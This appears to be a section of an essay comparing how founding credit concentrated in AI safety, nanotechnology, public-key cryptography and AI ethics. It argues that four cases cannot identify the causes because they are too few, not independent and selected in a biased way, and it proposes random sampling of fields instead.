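### The four fields side by side

The entries in this table are rough judgements, and "donors" includes any outside source of money.

| Field | Starting point | Donors at first | Online culture at first | Eminence of first organisers | Concentration of founding credit |
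|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | First organisation, 2000 | Very few | Strong | Low | High in short accounts, with two names |
| Nanotechnology | Drexler's paper, 1981 | Mixed, with large government programmes from 2000 | Weak | Low | High, but on Feynman, who organised nothing |
| Public-key cryptography | First open publication, 1976 | Ordinary research funding | None | Mixed, one professor and two students | Moderate, with five or six names |
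| AI ethics | Rapid growth from about 2015 | Probably many | Strong | Mixed | Unknown |

The comparison weakens the idea that concentrated credit requires internet forums. Feynman became known as the founder of nanotechnology through journals, reprints and speeches. A shortage of donors doesn't seem necessary either, because his share of the citations grew as the field's funding increased. Cryptography also counts against the idea that a field's youth explains concentrated credit, since its best-known names have hardly changed in fifty years.

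Being first is not enough to be credited as a founder. Feynman received little credit for three decades, and the GCHQ mathematicians never became known as founders. The evidence on whether fame helps is more mixed. Diffie had no doctorate and Merkle was a student, so people can become founders without being eminent first. But Feynman overtook Drexler in credit, while Hinton has not overtaken Yudkowsky or Bostrom. One difference is that Feynman was early as well as famous. Wiener was too, yet in most short histories of AI safety, the people who organised the field still get more credit than he does.

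Public-key cryptography suggests another explanation, missing from the table. Its founders produced separate results that could be named, so people still credit RSA and the Diffie–Hellman exchange to their respective inventors. Early AI safety researchers made overlapping arguments that changed as people discussed them. Readers who cannot tell who contributed what may find it easier to credit one or two people with everything.

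### Why four cases cannot settle it

Suppose that the concentration of credit, C, depended only on whether a field was young (Y), had few donors (D), was online (O) and had obscure organisers (E):

C = w₀ + w₁Y + w₂D + w₃O + w₄E

The weights w₁ to w₄ would show how much each feature mattered, and w₀ would be the concentration in a field with none of them. There are five unknowns, but four fields provide at most four equations, and only three until somebody measures credit in AI ethics. If any set of weights fits the cases, infinitely many others will fit equally well, and the effect of donors could be anything from zero to large. Real history is more complicated, because features can also strengthen each other.

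The fields have also influenced one another, so they are not four independent cases. Drexler later worked at FHI, and Wei Dai was a cryptographer before writing on LessWrong. Anthropologists call this lack of independence "Galton's problem", after Francis Galton, who pointed out in the 1880s that two societies may share a custom because one copied it from the other. If nanotechnology and AI safety have similar founding stories, this may be partly because some of the same people helped to tell both.

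The main error in such comparisons is choosing fields because they fit a theory. Suppose online culture had no effect on credit, half of all fields were online, and half had concentrated credit. About half of all fields would still match the theory that the two go together, by having both features or neither. A writer who looked at twenty fields would find about ten that matched, and could fill a table with four of them. Adding molecular biology, which the Rockefeller Foundation named, would make donors look more important, and adding the phage group would do the same for tireless organisers.

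The fields in the table are also a biased sample. Toumey investigated nanotechnology because its usual founding story looked doubtful, and cryptography is well documented because GCHQ's disclosure was so surprising. Fields in which the credit went to the obvious people attract less attention, so a table of famous puzzling cases will make credit look more arbitrary than it usually is.

A better study would set its rule for choosing fields before anyone looked at who received credit. Researchers could list every field that held its first specialist conference between 1970 and 2015, draw thirty at random and count the founders named in each. They would have to work from conference records rather than published histories, because a field that collapsed after five years probably has no written history and may have no agreed founder.
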